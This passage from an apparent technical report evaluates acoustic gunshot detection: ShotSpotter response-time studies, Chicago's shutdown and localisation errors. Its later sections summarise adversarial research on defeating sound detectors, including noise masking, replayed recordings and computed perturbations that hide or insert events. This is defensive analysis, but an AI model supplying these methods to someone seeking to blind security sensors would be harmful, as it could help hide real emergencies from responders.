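| Winston-Salem, North Carolina | Dispatch in 1.5 minutes, against 2.6 for calls |
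| Camden, New Jersey | Police response in 3.7 minutes, against 5.4 without it |
| Denver, Colorado | 14% faster than for calls about a shooting |
| Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania | About 5 minutes faster than for calls |
| Milwaukee, Wisconsin | Mixed |

Detroit is an exception. The Ford School reports that a 2026 study by Kinsman, Chaaban and colleagues found no meaningful effect on police response times there. Still, so many results from different researchers are hard to dismiss, and they are consistent with the Prague exercise, where detectors also picked up loud incidents before callers reported them.

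Alerts also seem to give more accurate locations than callers do. In more than 26% of the Kansas City cases, the alert and the call gave locations more than a block apart. That alone doesn't show which was right, but patrol cars in both cities stopped closer to the reported location when officers were following an alert. Police in Kansas City also collected more ballistic evidence after the system arrived, which they could hardly have done if its locations were usually wrong. Calculating a sound's location, with the errors that can involve, is a separate problem from determining whether it was a gunshot.

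### Delays to other emergencies

Officers who search an empty street for 20 minutes cannot answer another call. Topper and Ferrazares measured the resulting delays in Chicago, where districts received ShotSpotter at different times between January 2017 and May 2018 and ten never received it. They compared the change in response times in each district after it got the system with the change over the same period in districts that did not yet have it. This removes citywide trends, provided that response times in the districts would otherwise have changed in parallel.

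For Priority 1 calls to 911, dispatchers took about one minute (23%) longer to find an available officer, and officers arrived nearly two minutes (13%) later. The delays were longer on days with fewer officers on duty and at times of day with more alerts, which is consistent with the alerts keeping officers busy. Police were also about 9% less likely to make an arrest after these calls, and 14% less likely in cases of domestic battery.

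The study has two main weaknesses. About 45% of the arrival times are missing, probably because officers forgot to report them, though the dispatch times are complete. The rollout also coincided closely with the opening of the police support centres, which may have changed response times on their own. The pattern across busy and quiet periods makes the study's explanation more convincing, but the exact size of the delay is uncertain.

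A gunshot detection alert can get officers to a shooting sooner while people with other emergencies, such as someone calling about a violent partner, wait longer. A city that measures only its response to gunfire will overstate the benefit.

### What happened after Chicago switched it off

Mayor Brandon Johnson ended Chicago's use of the system in September 2024, so researchers could look for the same effect in reverse. In May 2026, the UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* reported that police reached Priority 1 emergencies an average of 4.2 minutes faster after the shutdown in areas that used to have sensors. The analysis excluded calls about gunshots. Rob Vargas, the sociologist who leads the project, explained in WTTW News' *CPD Officers Responded Faster to 911 Calls on South, West Sides* (2026) that police data did not always separate alerts from calls.

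The headline figure overstates the case because response times also improved where there had never been sensors. The project made a second comparison as well, using the same nine months of two successive years:

| Periods compared | Improvement in areas that had sensors | Improvement in other areas | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months before and after the shutdown | 4.2 min | 2.0 min | 2.2 min |
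| January to September, 2024 and 2025 | 2.4 min | 1.1 min | 1.3 min |

SoundThinking objects that the first comparison is between a spring and summer with sensors and an autumn and winter without them. City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* makes the same criticism and adds that the winter drop in calls matters most in high-crime areas, where the sensors were. The monthly figures support this criticism. If the shutdown had freed officers for other work, the benefit should have appeared within weeks. But compared with the other areas, responses in the former sensor areas were less than a minute faster in October and November, and more than two minutes faster only in December.

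The company also says that a fair year-on-year comparison would show almost no effect, but the project's year-on-year comparison shows a difference of 1.3 minutes. That comparison accounts for seasonal differences but not for the large fall in crime in 2025, which could have freed more officers in the busiest districts with or without ShotSpotter. The company is right that quiet areas on the North Side are a poor control group for the South and West Sides.

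SoundThinking's other objections are weaker. Excluding gunshot calls was reasonable because the study measured how quickly police respond to other calls, though it would be a serious flaw in a study of response times to shootings. The company also complains that the project published no methodology, but the UChicago Justice Project's *After ShotSpotter* page offers data and code for replication, and SoundThinking reproduced the 4.2-minute figure from the project's public files.

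Alderman Brian Hopkins, who chairs the council's public safety committee, told Axios for *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026) that there was "no causation established". He is right about this analysis on its own, because a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the shutdown from everything else that changed in Chicago. But the direction and rough size of the result agree with what Topper and Ferrazares found, using a stronger design, when the system was installed. Together, the two studies make it likely that the alerts delayed other emergency responses by a minute or two, so the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that the alerts did not delay other responses.

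### Shootings that nobody phones in

The best argument for gunshot detection is that it can send help when no one calls. A person who is shot in an empty lot at night may have no other chance, and average response times leave out such cases because they include only calls that someone made. "What about when there are no calls?" asked Peter Chico, an alderman and former police officer, when WTTW News showed him the figures for his ward.

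*Facing City Council grilling, Johnson administration suddenly announces gunshot detection 'pilot'* (Hecke, 2026) reports that the news site CWB Chicago has identified 95 shooting victims since the shutdown who appeared to wait a long time for help in areas that used to have sensors. In some cases nobody called, and in others the callers gave too little information for officers to find the victim. Of these victims, 61% died, compared with 21% of everyone shot in the city that year.

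The comparison of death rates proves little, because the site looked for delayed cases, and a victim who dies at once cannot call for help. There is also no comparable count from the years when the sensors were on, even though they missed three in ten shootings that hit someone. But the cases do show the kind of harm a city accepts when it relies only on callers to report shootings.

Police records allow a rough estimate of how often the system prevented that harm. Between December 2020 and May 2024, Chicago officers gave aid to 498 gunshot victims after an alert, and 30 of those cases, about nine a year, had no matching 911 call. The system cost the city about $9 million a year, or roughly $1 million for each of those 30 victims. Some people would consider that money well spent, and the figure doesn't count any benefit from evidence or from reaching the other 468 victims sooner.

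Supporters cite a much larger benefit. SoundThinking says that researchers at the University of Chicago Crime Lab, a separate group from the Justice Project, compared shootings on either side of police district boundaries and found death rates about 4 percentage points lower on the side with sensors. Applied to 2,124 shootings in 2023, that comes to 85 lives a year, though the researchers put the chance that the system saves any lives at only about three in four. The estimate is hard to reconcile with police records, which show that officers aided about 142 victims a year after alerts. The system would have had to save a number of lives equal to 60% of those victims. Chicago also never used ShotSpotter to dispatch paramedics, and Vital City reports that faster ambulances did not reduce deaths in Camden. A real but smaller effect seems more likely.

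The company's claim that only 12% of gunfire leads to a 911 call comes from comparing calls with ShotSpotter alerts in Washington and Oakland. The comparison treats every alert as a real shot. If half the alerts were false, the true share would be about 24%. Most unreported gunfire also hits nobody, so the 12% figure is weak evidence of how many wounded people are waiting for help.

Gunshot detection may make people less likely to call 911. In Detroit, Kinsman and colleagues estimated that weekly 911 calls about gunshots fell by 42% after the system arrived, although they began to rise again the following year. SoundThinking reports that calls in Pittsburgh have fallen by half and concludes that the city now depends on its sensors for those incidents. Calls did not change in Chicago. Where calls do fall, the risk is that residents assume the microphones have already reported a shot, and nobody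 calls about the shots that the microphones miss.

Gunshot sensors help police find evidence of unreported gunfire. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation* studied a 12-month pilot and found that alerts with no matching 911 call led to evidence in 71 additional incidents, almost doubling the total, and to arrests in seven. When an incident produced both an alert and a call, the alert did not make police more likely to find evidence or make an arrest.

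### Whether fewer people get shot

In the largest study, more evidence and faster police arrival did not lead to fewer shootings. Piza and colleagues compared areas covered by gunshot detection with similar uncovered areas in Chicago and Kansas City and found no reduction in fatal shootings, nonfatal shootings or other violent gun felonies. Police recovered more guns but did not solve a larger share of shootings in either city. The team also reviewed seven earlier evaluations of investigations, and none had found an increase in solved cases.

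A few results are more favourable. SoundThinking cites a study of Winston-Salem that found 24% fewer aggravated assaults and homicides in the covered area. In Durham, researchers could not tell from their data whether the pilot had affected gun violence.

Chicago's experience after the shutdown is evidence against the prediction that violence would surge without the sensors. Homicides fell by about 29% citywide in 2025 and by about 32% in the neighbourhoods that had lost the sensors, according to WTTW News' *Chicago to Test New Gunshot Detection System* (2026). Because the citywide fall was almost as large, these figures are not evidence that the shutdown reduced homicides. They also don't measure whether the alerts were accurate, since a system can detect gunfire accurately without reducing violence.

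### Harm from armed responses

In March 2021, a Chicago officer responding to an alert shot and killed 13-year-old Adam Toledo. Johnson has blamed the system for Toledo's death. Even a correct alert can lead to a shooting like this, because it sends officers into a street expecting someone with a gun, and they may meet anyone there. False alerts add more of these encounters with no chance of finding a shooter or helping a victim.

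Chicago also agreed to a $90,000 settlement with the MacArthur Justice Center, which alleged that police used alerts as a pretext to stop and search people nearby. The city will pay $500,000 to a man whom prosecutors charged with murder in 2020 on the basis of an alert.

Piza and colleagues found that alerts and 911 calls led to stops and arrests at similar levels, with no additional racial disparity in most instances. This favours the system, but it concerns what happens after each report. If alerts double the number of reports and each is equally likely to end in a stop, the number of stops also doubles. In Chicago, the additional stops happened only on the South and West Sides, whose residents are mostly Black and Latino.

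### What cities decided in 2026

Chicago is still trying to replace the system. Nine companies, including SoundThinking, have bid for a contract that requires alerts within 60 seconds and 95% accuracy citywide. In October 2026 the administration announced a trial in six districts, partly to check vendors' claims independently. It halted the plan after aldermen objected and now intends to test products from several companies, according to WTTW News' *New Survey Finds Support for Gunshot Detection System* (2026). On 3 November, nearly 72% of voters called for a replacement.

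The Chicago City Council voted on 18 November to give the city's chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay, as Lum (2026) reported in *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*. The vote was 43 to 7, and the city had not awarded a contract by 3 December, according to Focal News' *Chicago City Council to Weigh Divvy Contract Extension and Gunshot Detection Pilot* (2026). More than half the council wants the old sensors back in the meantime.

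In a September poll of 1,108 adult residents for WTTW News, 69% thought a gunshot detection system was likely to speed up police responses to gun violence, and 59% thought it was likely to send police to places where nobody had fired a gun. Evidence from other cities and Chicago's own records suggests that both expectations are right.

Detroit's council voted 5 to 4 on 30 June to renew its ShotSpotter contract despite concerns about privacy and the $2.1 million cost (WRGA, *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract*, 2026). The Ford School had advised against renewal, citing the study that found no meaningful effect on response times or arrests. In New Bedford, Massachusetts, the contract had expired but the sensors were still active in August, and the city was in new talks with the company, according to *ShotSpotter may not shut down in New Bedford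 after all* (Bianchi and Lennon, 2026).

Cape Town stopped using its gunshot detection system in mid-2026, ten years after the first pilot, while the council said it was reviewing a renewal. The city had reported 3,893 alerts in the 2024/25 financial year and credited the system with helping police recover firearms. But allAfrica's *Did Cape Town's Gunshot Detection System Work?* (2026) reports that nobody had published an independent audit of its accuracy, false alerts or response times. Cape Town therefore had to decide with less evidence than Chicago had, even though it could have started collecting it in 2016.

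## Why timing and position outputs can fail in their own ways

A gunshot detection system can identify a gunshot correctly and still send police to the wrong street. The example city requires its network to report 90% of gunfire incidents. Of the reported incidents, the network must place 90% within 25 metres of the shooter and alert the dispatcher to 95% within 60 seconds. If location and timing errors are independent, a network that only just meets all three targets will report about 77% of all incidents both on time and within 25 metres of the shooter.

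Errors in time and position also have their own causes, and a better classifier removes few of them.

### Errors in time

The household detector described earlier makes 250 separate decisions per class in ten seconds. If each had a 99% chance of being right and errors were independent, only 8% of ten-second recordings would have all 250 right for a given class. In practice, errors cluster, and a cluster can cover an entire short event.

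Each decision also depends on the sound around the frame. The model may use footsteps before a bang as evidence that the bang was a door. This usually helps, but the same bang can get a different score in different surroundings, so a test on isolated clips is a poor guide to live use. Some systems also use context other than sound. Calhoun, Dunson and colleagues (2021), who worked at ShotSpotter, describe the company's classifier in *Precision and accuracy of acoustic gunshot location in an urban environment*. It classifies an image that combines plots of the sound with the time of day and the locations of recent incidents nearby, so two identical bangs could get different labels on different nights.

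A loud sound can hide a quieter one that overlaps it. If an alarm sounder is 20 decibels louder than a door in the same frequency bands, the door raises the combined level by only 0.04 decibels. Overlapping sounds of the same class cause a different problem. A basic activity matrix has only one row for gunshots, so it would show two people firing at once as one event. DCASE's *Spatial Semantic Segmentation of Sound Scenes*, a separate task in the 2026 challenge, added same-class overlaps because they are common in real surroundings.

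Even one wrong decision by the detector can change what an operator thinks happened. In the invented example below, a fire alarm beeps every two seconds, and a worker opens a door to leave after the first beep. The detector misses that beep because of noise from a passing truck. The frames are one second long to keep the table small.

| Second | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
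| Alarm: actual | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Alarm: reported | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Door opening: actual | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Door opening: reported | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The log now shows the door opening before the alarm, as if someone had come in and set it off. Eleven of the 12 decisions are correct, precision is 100% and F1 is 86%, but these standard scores don't show that the order is wrong.

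Smoothing could cause more errors than the truck. A median filter three frames wide, applied to the actual rows, would delete the door event and move every beep one second later. Smoothing can also merge events, because the nine-frame filter described earlier fills any isolated gap of 160 ms or less. Two bangs that close together can become one, and the operator can then no longer tell how many shots were fired.

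The same trade-off applies when gunshot sensors time a shot. ShotSpotter's software looks for a sudden rise in sound by comparing the level just before and just after each moment. A longer comparison window triggers less often on echoes but makes it harder to separate shots in quick succession. Calhoun and colleagues found that 50 ms worked well. The window can't be much longer, because an automatic weapon firing 950 rounds a minute leaves only 63 ms between shots.

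### Calculating a position from arrival times

A gunshot network doesn't know when the gun fired, so it has to work from the differences between arrival times at its sensors:

path difference = speed of sound × difference in arrival time

The path difference is how much farther the sound travelled to one sensor than to the other. All points with the same path difference lie on a curve called a hyperbola. A third sensor gives a second curve, and the shooter should be where the two cross.

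The curves used to locate a sound sometimes cross at two points, only one of which is the real position. Rhinehart, Chronister and colleagues (2020), in *Acoustic localization of terrestrial wildlife*, reviewed 95 field studies and found that many papers wrongly treat three microphones as enough to fix a position on flat ground. It takes four to rule out the false position, which can be up to 100 metres from the real one.

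Suppose two sensors, A and B, stand 400 metres apart on a straight street, and someone fires a gun between them, 100 metres from A and 300 metres from B. At 343 metres a second, the speed of sound at 20 °C, the sound reaches B 0.583 seconds after A. The system calculates a path difference of 200 metres and places the shot correctly. The table shows what happens when one thing goes wrong.

| Problem | Calculated path difference | Position error |
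|---|---|---|
| B's clock is 10 ms fast | 203.4 m | 1.7 m |
| The air is at −1 °C, but the system assumes 20 °C | 207.6 m | 3.8 m |
| A wind of 10 m/s blows from A towards B | 188.5 m | 5.7 m |
| B picks up only an echo, whose path is 100 m longer | 300 m | 50 m |

The echo reaches B 0.29 seconds later than the direct sound would have. The echo is the only one of these problems that breaks the city's 25-metre limit by itself.

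Rhinehart and colleagues report that the clocks in field recorders can drift by 1 to 10 seconds a day. At one second a day, a 10 ms error builds up in about 14 minutes. ShotSpotter's sensors avoid this by correcting their clocks with GPS. In a test with simulated shots, the arrival times they recorded varied by only about 0.1 ms, the time sound takes to travel about 3 centimetres. The times were also off by about 0.3 ms on average, but an offset that all the sensors share cancels out when the system subtracts one arrival time from another.

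Clock errors matter far more in small arrays that estimate only a direction. *An Energy Efficient Synchronization Protocol for Target Tracking* gives the approximate error, in radians, for two microphones a distance d apart:

direction error = speed of sound × clock error / (d × sin θ)

Here θ is the angle between the incoming sound and the line through the microphones. With microphones 10 centimetres apart and sound arriving from the side (θ = 90°), a clock error of 0.1 ms shifts the estimated direction by about 20 degrees. Small arrays therefore usually have their microphones wired to one recorder. In simulations for *On the Challenges of Acoustic Energy Mapping Using a WASN*, two common methods had position errors that grew almost in proportion to the clock error, while a third method still found the source.

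**Weather.** Temperature is easy to correct for because nearby airports publish readings accurate to about 1 °C. Wind is harder because it varies from street to street and with height. It also bends sound upwards on the upwind side of the shooter, so sensors there may not detect the shot at all, leaving the network without measurements from that side.

Gunshot sensors in a city seldom have a clear line to the shooter. Sound usually bends over a rooftop to reach them, which adds little distance because buildings are low compared with the spacing between sensors. Large errors occur when a building blocks the path over the rooftops too and the first sound to arrive is a reflection.

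ShotSpotter deals with echoes by using more sensors than the calculation needs. The software picks a set of arrival times, calculates a position from them, and predicts when the sound should have reached each sensor. It then searches for the largest set in which the predictions and measurements agree. An echo usually fails this check because the extra distance it travels is different for each sensor. The method works best with at least two more sensors than the minimum. In the test described below, the accepted arrival times were within 40 ms of the prediction. That tolerance easily excludes the 0.29-second echo, but a 10 ms clock error could go unnoticed.

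### Sensor layout and failed sensors

The same clock error can shift the calculated position much more in some places than in others. Suppose three sensors stand in a row, 200 metres apart, and someone fires a gun in a field 1,000 metres from the middle one, at right angles to the row. The sound reaches the two outer sensors only 58 ms after the middle one. If the middle sensor's clock is 10 ms slow, the calculated distance is about 850 metres, and if it is 10 ms fast, the distance is about 1,210 metres. The calculated position is therefore wrong by 150 to 210 metres, whereas the same clock error moved the shot on the street by less than 2 metres.

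A position is most reliable when sensors surround the source. Near the edge of a network, one failed sensor can leave the shooter outside the area that the remaining sensors surround. Those sensors may still detect the shot and produce a point on the map, but that point can be much less reliable. A city should ask the supplier for an expected error with each alert, calculated from the sensors that detected the shot, and show it to the dispatcher as a circle or ellipse on the map.

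Height is particularly difficult to estimate because most sensors in a city are at similar heights. Calhoun and colleagues found that even in hilly Pittsburgh, the network could not identify which floor of a building a shot came from.

In the compressor hall, the crew goes to the compressor below the pair of detectors that reports a leak, without using arrival times. A large leak may trigger several pairs at once, and comparing loudness is an unreliable way to choose between them because a metal casing can block the sound on one side and reflect it on the other. Tests there should therefore include leaks staged between the compressors as well as directly below the detectors.

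### How accurate gunshot positions were in a live test

The best public measurements come from a December 2018 test in Pittsburgh, where police fired three handguns into a bullet trap at nine surveyed places. Calhoun and colleagues report that the system detected all 162 incidents, counting each single shot or burst as one, and placed 96.9% of them within 25 metres. It missed three of the 324 individual shots, all at one location. When the researchers recalculated positions using random subsets of the sensors, 96% of shots were within 15 metres as long as six or more sensors took part.

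These results would meet the example city's target, and they agree with the favourable location findings from Kansas City. But the test conditions were good. There was hardly any wind, and Pittsburgh had unusually many sensors, with 7.5 to 12.4 per square kilometre around the test sites, while other networks have as few as two. All 162 incidents also came from only nine places, so they are weak evidence of how accurate the system would be on a street with different echoes. A city can copy the subset method at little cost by recalculating every position from its own live-fire test with one or two sensors left out, to find where losing them would push the error past the 25-metre limit.

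Voices are harder to locate than gunshots, partly because they seldom start as sharply. The nearest evidence is from wildlife research. *Localizing wild chimpanzees with passive acoustics* reports an average error of 27 metres with recorders about 540 metres apart. It also lists other studies, in which the error was 58 metres for orangutan calls with recorders 500 metres apart and less than 3 metres for wrens with microphones 75 metres apart. Two studies of wolves, with recorders at least a kilometre apart, had errors of 20 and 167 metres. A city that added distress detection to its gunshot sensors should expect errors of tens of metres at best, even where enough sensors picked up the voice to locate it.

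### Scoring what, when and where together

Joint detection and localisation systems use one small microphone array and a neural network to report the class, time and direction of each sound. *Stereo Sound Event Localization and Detection with Onscreen/Offscreen Classification* (Shimada, Politis and colleagues, 2025) describes the baseline system for that year's DCASE challenge. In every frame, the baseline can report up to three sounds of each class, each with a direction and a distance. Berghi and Jackson (2026), in *ToS*, argue that single models often struggle with this combined task, so they combine three specialised networks.

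The main score in 2025 was an F1 that counted a report as correct only if the class was right, the direction was within 20 degrees of the true direction, and the distance error was smaller than the true distance. A sound that was correctly named but placed 25 degrees off counted as both a false alarm and a miss.

The challenge also published the average direction error, which is easy to misread because it covers only sounds that the system classified correctly. Among the entries listed by DCASE, two systems had nearly equal direction errors of 13.2 and 13.3 degrees, but one had an F1 of 28.5% and the other 47.0%. A supplier could quote the lower-scoring system's direction error and leave out how many sounds it missed or misclassified.

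The best audio-only system had an F1 of 50.4%, a direction error of 12.2 degrees and a distance error of 26.9%. At 20 metres, 12.2 degrees is about 4.3 metres to one side. If the compressors in the example hall stood 10 metres apart, an error of 5 metres would be enough to point to the wrong one, so with this average error many reports would identify the wrong machine. The hall's leak detectors work differently, but a plant might well consider such an array for locating mechanical faults.

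Two features of the 2025 test made it easier than real use. The clips were in stereo, which can't distinguish front from back, so the organisers moved all the sources behind the listener to the mirror position in front. A system therefore got full credit for placing a sound in front when it was actually behind. The distance limit was also very loose. Shimada and colleagues calculated that a perfect detector that always gave the average distance for each class would score 98%, with a distance error of 30.8%. The best real system's distances were only slightly more accurate, so they say little about how far away a particular sound was.

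### What the 2026 results show about real rooms

The 2026 challenge replaced single directions with the maps described earlier, which outline the area each sound comes from. According to DCASE's *Semantic Acoustic Imaging for Sound Event Localization and Detection from Spatial Audio*, the recordings came from real rooms and covered 13 everyday classes, such as speech, footsteps, doors and telephones. Systems had to produce ten maps a second from four microphones, while the organisers made the reference maps from 32.

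The score is average precision, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds and has a maximum of 1. A report counts as correct if its area overlaps enough with the reference area of the same class. Overlap is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover together. The table converts the required overlap into degrees for a small source that the scoring software draws as a single round spot. Larger sources allow larger offsets, but the system also has to get their size right.

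| Overlap required | Offset allowed for a small source | Best system's average precision |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 13° | 0.270 |
| 50% | about 7° | 0.054 |
| 75% | about 3° | 0.0001 |

DCASE gives the winning entry, from a team led by the Chinese University of Hong Kong, an overall score of 0.108, the average of these three figures. The second-placed team scored 0.066, and the other three teams in the audio-only track scored 0.02 or less. Video hardly helped, as the highest score with cameras was 0.022, and Samsung, the only company to enter both tracks, scored almost the same with and without them.

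These scores look worse than the 2025 results partly because the new task also requires the outline of each sound, but they support the same practical conclusion. In an ordinary room, a small array with current software can often give a rough direction, but it can't reliably separate two machines or doorways a few degrees apart. The test had no classes for gunshots, leaks or failing machines, so a site would have to measure its own accuracy for those sounds.

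A system can map sound reasonably well and still discard most of what an operator needs. In an abstract published with the results, Kwon and Choi of the Korea Institute of Science and Technology report that the official baseline mapped the sound energy reasonably well but had a detection score of only 0.0003 on the development recordings. They blame its single confidence threshold, which discarded correct detections with low scores while letting background noise through. Running the detector at a very low threshold and then re-ranking its reports raised the score to 0.021.

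The opposite failure, a correct label with the wrong position, is more dangerous because nobody notices it at first. The dispatcher has every reason to trust the alert, and a recording of the shots will seem to confirm it. Police then search an empty street while the victim is around the corner, and the unsuccessful search may be logged as a false alarm. A site should therefore count an alert as a success only if the class is correct and the time and position are within their limits.

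### An outside sound that misleads a drone

The errors described so far are all accidental. Shor, Baskin and Bronstein (2026), in *On Adversarial Attacks In Acoustic Localization*, tested whether someone could deliberately cause position errors with a loudspeaker. Many more studies have examined whether similar methods can change an event's label.

The drone in this study navigates indoors using the sound of its own rotors. Microphones around the drone record the rotor noise and its reflections from the walls, and a neural network estimates the drone's position from that mixture. The researchers didn't fly a drone; they simulated the sound in acoustic models of an apartment, an office and another room. They assumed a white-box attacker, who knows the network's internals, with one fixed loudspeaker.

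The attacker's sound was a mixture of steady tones between 50 and 2,000 Hz that repeated in step with the rotors, which makes it harder to notice. The researchers adjusted the strength of each tone to maximize the position error throughout the room. They limited the sound to half the average amplitude and power of the drone's own sound.

In the apartment, the average error rose from 4.9% to 37.4% of the room's size. In a room 10 metres across, the error would grow from about half a metre to nearly 4 metres. The loudspeaker did about as much harm in the middle of the room as in a position chosen by the computer. Attempts to make the drone report one particular false position worked almost everywhere for some targets and failed completely for others.

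Even without an attacker, the strongest white noise in the tests tripled the error to 14.7%, so a system can lose much of its accuracy just because a building is noisy.

The proposed defence uses the fact that the drone controls its own sound. It delays all the rotors by a small step, j, which shifts their sound in time but leaves the loudspeaker's unchanged. At time j, the delayed rotors sound just as the undelayed ones did at time 0. Subtracting the two recordings therefore cancels the rotors and leaves only the change in the loudspeaker's sound, p:

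recording at time j with delay j − recording at time 0 with no delay = p(j) − p(0)

Repeating this for every step in the cycle recovers the interfering sound except for its starting value, p(0), which the researchers set to zero. The system then subtracts the recovered sound from the recording and estimates the position again. The average error fell to just under 6%, nearly as low as without an attack.

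This is a strong result in the simulation, but the method takes several seconds to recover a single interfering sound. A drone moving at 2 metres a second would cover several metres in that time, and the reflections would change as it moved. The calculation also requires the interfering sound to repeat unchanged. Shor and colleagues expect the defence to work against several fixed loudspeakers, but they didn't test this. They also didn't test the defence against an attacker who adapts to it, or with positions in three dimensions.

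### What applies to fixed microphones

The study shows that an attacker may not need access to a device to corrupt its position output, because outside sound mixes with the real signal at the microphones. The small arrays in the DCASE tests also use neural networks to estimate direction, so they may have a similar weakness. Shor and colleagues tested only a drone that locates itself, so their error figures don't apply to an array that locates other sounds.

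There is less reason to expect the same attack to work on a city gunshot network. Steady tones lack the sudden rise that triggers its sensors, and the network calculates position from geometry instead of learning it. If someone played a recorded gunshot through one loudspeaker, the network would raise a false alarm but locate the loudspeaker correctly. A loud noise near several sensors could still mask a real shot at those sensors and leave only others that are badly placed to locate it. The study tested none of these cases and included no outdoor sensors, gunshots or gas leaks.

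The defence doesn't transfer either, because it only works on a sound that the system makes itself. A city can't delay a gunshot by a few milliseconds and record it again, but it can play a known sound from a known place and check the calculated position. Rhinehart and colleagues report that wildlife researchers already use such sounds to align their recorders' clocks. In a fixed network, regular tests of this kind would reveal a drifting clock or a sensor that someone had moved, but they would not remove an interfering sound.

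## What experiments on deliberate manipulation have shown

Besides the loudspeaker attack that misled a simulated drone, someone who wants to defeat a sound detector can play it a recording, drown out the real event, interfere with the audio before it reaches the software, or tamper with the data used to train the model. Researchers have concentrated on attacks that exploit the neural network itself, but these are the least likely kind at most sites.

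A threat model is a written statement of who might attack a system, what they can access and what they want to achieve. Attackers of a detector usually want to hide a real event or cause a false alarm. The table lists the main methods of attack by the access each one needs.

| Route | What the attacker needs | Likely aim |
|---|---|---|
| Playing a recorded sound | A loudspeaker within range of the microphone | False alarm |
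| Masking with noise | A loudspeaker near the microphone when the event happens | Missed event |
| Altering the digital stream | Access to the sensor, network or recorder | Either |
| Computed perturbation | Knowledge of the model or a related one, or a way to query it, plus a loudspeaker or the digital stream | Either |
| Tampering with training data | Access to recordings or labels before training | Missed events of one kind |

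An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a sound, computed to make a model give a wrong output. The drone study was a white-box test, whereas in a black-box test the attacker can only observe the model's outputs.

Most experiments with computed perturbations assume that the attacker controls the digital audio. An attacker with that control can replace the live audio with a recording of a quiet night without knowing anything about the model, so the experiments matter mainly where somebody would notice this crude substitution.

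### Recordings and noise against real devices

The best evidence on the two simplest routes comes from *Audio Attacks and Defenses against AED Systems* (dos Santos and Nilizadeh, 2021). It assumes a burglar who knows nothing about the detector's model but can bring a loudspeaker. To test Google Nest smart-home devices that could report breaking glass, dos Santos and Nilizadeh smashed 48 bottles, cups and plates one or two metres away. Noise from the loudspeaker raised the sound level in the room from 60 to 70 or 75 decibels.

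| Sound | Detected |
|---|---|
| Recorded glass break, played through a loudspeaker | 0 of 15 |
| Real glass, no added noise | 6 of 18 |
| Real glass with background noise | 2 of 18 |
| Real glass with white noise | 1 of 12 |

The devices responded differently to recordings and real glass. If they had detected both equally often, they would have had about a 0.2% chance of missing all 15 recordings. Google may have designed them to reject recordings, or a portable loudspeaker may reproduce a glass break poorly. A defender can test replay on site with a loudspeaker rather than assume that it always or never works.

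The effect of noise is less certain. Detection fell from 33% to 10% with the two kinds of noise combined, but with so few breakages, a difference that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The devices also missed 12 of 18 breakages with no attacker present, which is a bigger concern for homeowners. Google may have improved the devices since.

dos Santos and Nilizadeh also added noise digitally to test clips for their own classifiers. Half the clips contained the target sound, and accuracy was 99% before the attack. Traffic and conversation cut it to 71% for glass and 92% for gunshots. The published precision figures show that almost all the errors were misses, so the classifiers missed about 58% of the glass breaks and 16% of the gunshots.

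White noise impaired gunshot detection more, and at the highest noise level the classifier missed every shot. The paper's abstract gives a success rate of nearly 100% at a much lower level, but the reported accuracy at that level was 59%, which means the noise hid about 82% of the shots. That is still a serious failure, and anyone can generate white noise.

### Early experiments with computed changes

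The first studies of computed perturbations, in 2019 and 2020, attacked classifiers that name the sound in a whole clip. The perturbations worked on the exact file they were computed for, but *Robustness of Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification* showed that simple processing such as MP3 compression, resampling, reverberation or added white noise often undid them. White noise was the most consistent, defeating the attack in about 74% of cases.

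*Adversarial Attacks Against Audio Surveillance Systems* (Ntalampiras, 2022) tested attacks on a classifier that sorted city sounds into gunshots, car crashes and background noise with 99.1% accuracy. Making the classifier mistake background noise for an emergency worked almost every time. Hiding a gunshot or crash worked in at most about 15% of cases, even with much larger changes to the audio. One possible reason is that a gunshot is loud and abrupt, so the attacker has to cancel a strong signal instead of adding a weak one.

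That difference matters to a defender because an average success rate could combine an easy attack with a nearly impossible one. But the experiment changed the spectrogram directly, and someone who can only add sound in a room has much less control over it. The paper describes an attacker with no knowledge of the model, but the four attack methods it used normally require access to the model's internals, so it is safer to treat the results as white-box.

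In a master's thesis, *Adversarial attacks and robustness in deep neural networks for sound event detection*, Alexandropoulos (2025) ran a true black-box test, using search methods that need only the model's outputs. The highest success rate was 76%, with the original sound 5 decibels above the added noise, or about three times its energy. When the noise was 15 to 20 decibels below the sound, success fell to between 40% and 50% on vulnerable models and under 20% on the more robust ones. Despite the title, the two datasets label only whole clips, so the results don't cover detecting when events start and stop.

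### Inserting and deleting events

The most direct evidence on event detection comes from an October 2025 study by Su and colleagues, who describe their attack as the first adversarial attack on polyphonic detectors. The attacker tries to insert or delete a chosen event without changing the rest of the output. In the shop recording, for example, the attacker might delete the breaking glass from the log but keep the shout, so that the log still looks normal.

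The study tested a CRNN of the kind that won the 2017 DCASE challenge on 25-second clips, and ATST-SED, a newer transformer, on 10-second clips of household sounds. The researchers assumed the attacker had full knowledge of each model, and they computed a separate alteration for every recording. They optimised each alteration to push the chosen part of the activity matrix towards the attacker's values, with a penalty for changes elsewhere in the matrix.

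The table gives the results for single edits lasting three seconds. A cell is one class in one frame.

| | CRNN | ATST-SED |
|---|---|---|
| Target frames changed as intended | 81.81% | 91.77% |
| Other cells changed by accident | 5.18% | 0.67% |
| Level of the original sound above the added noise | 20.16 dB | 13.55 dB |
| Editing Precision | 94.56% | 99.11% |

Older methods that altered the whole clip changed more of the target frames than the new attack did, 91% to 93% on the CRNN and about 99% on ATST-SED. But they also changed 12% to 15% of the other cells on the CRNN and about 3.6% on ATST-SED. A third older method, which altered only part of the clip, changed fewer of the other cells than the new attack but only 51% of the target frames on ATST-SED. The new attack is therefore an advance for an attacker who wants the rest of the output to stay plausible.

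The researchers conclude that the older CRNN resists attack better than ATST-SED. However, they tested the two models on different recordings and allowed larger changes to the sound when attacking ATST-SED, so the comparison is not like for like.

### Why the headline score misleads

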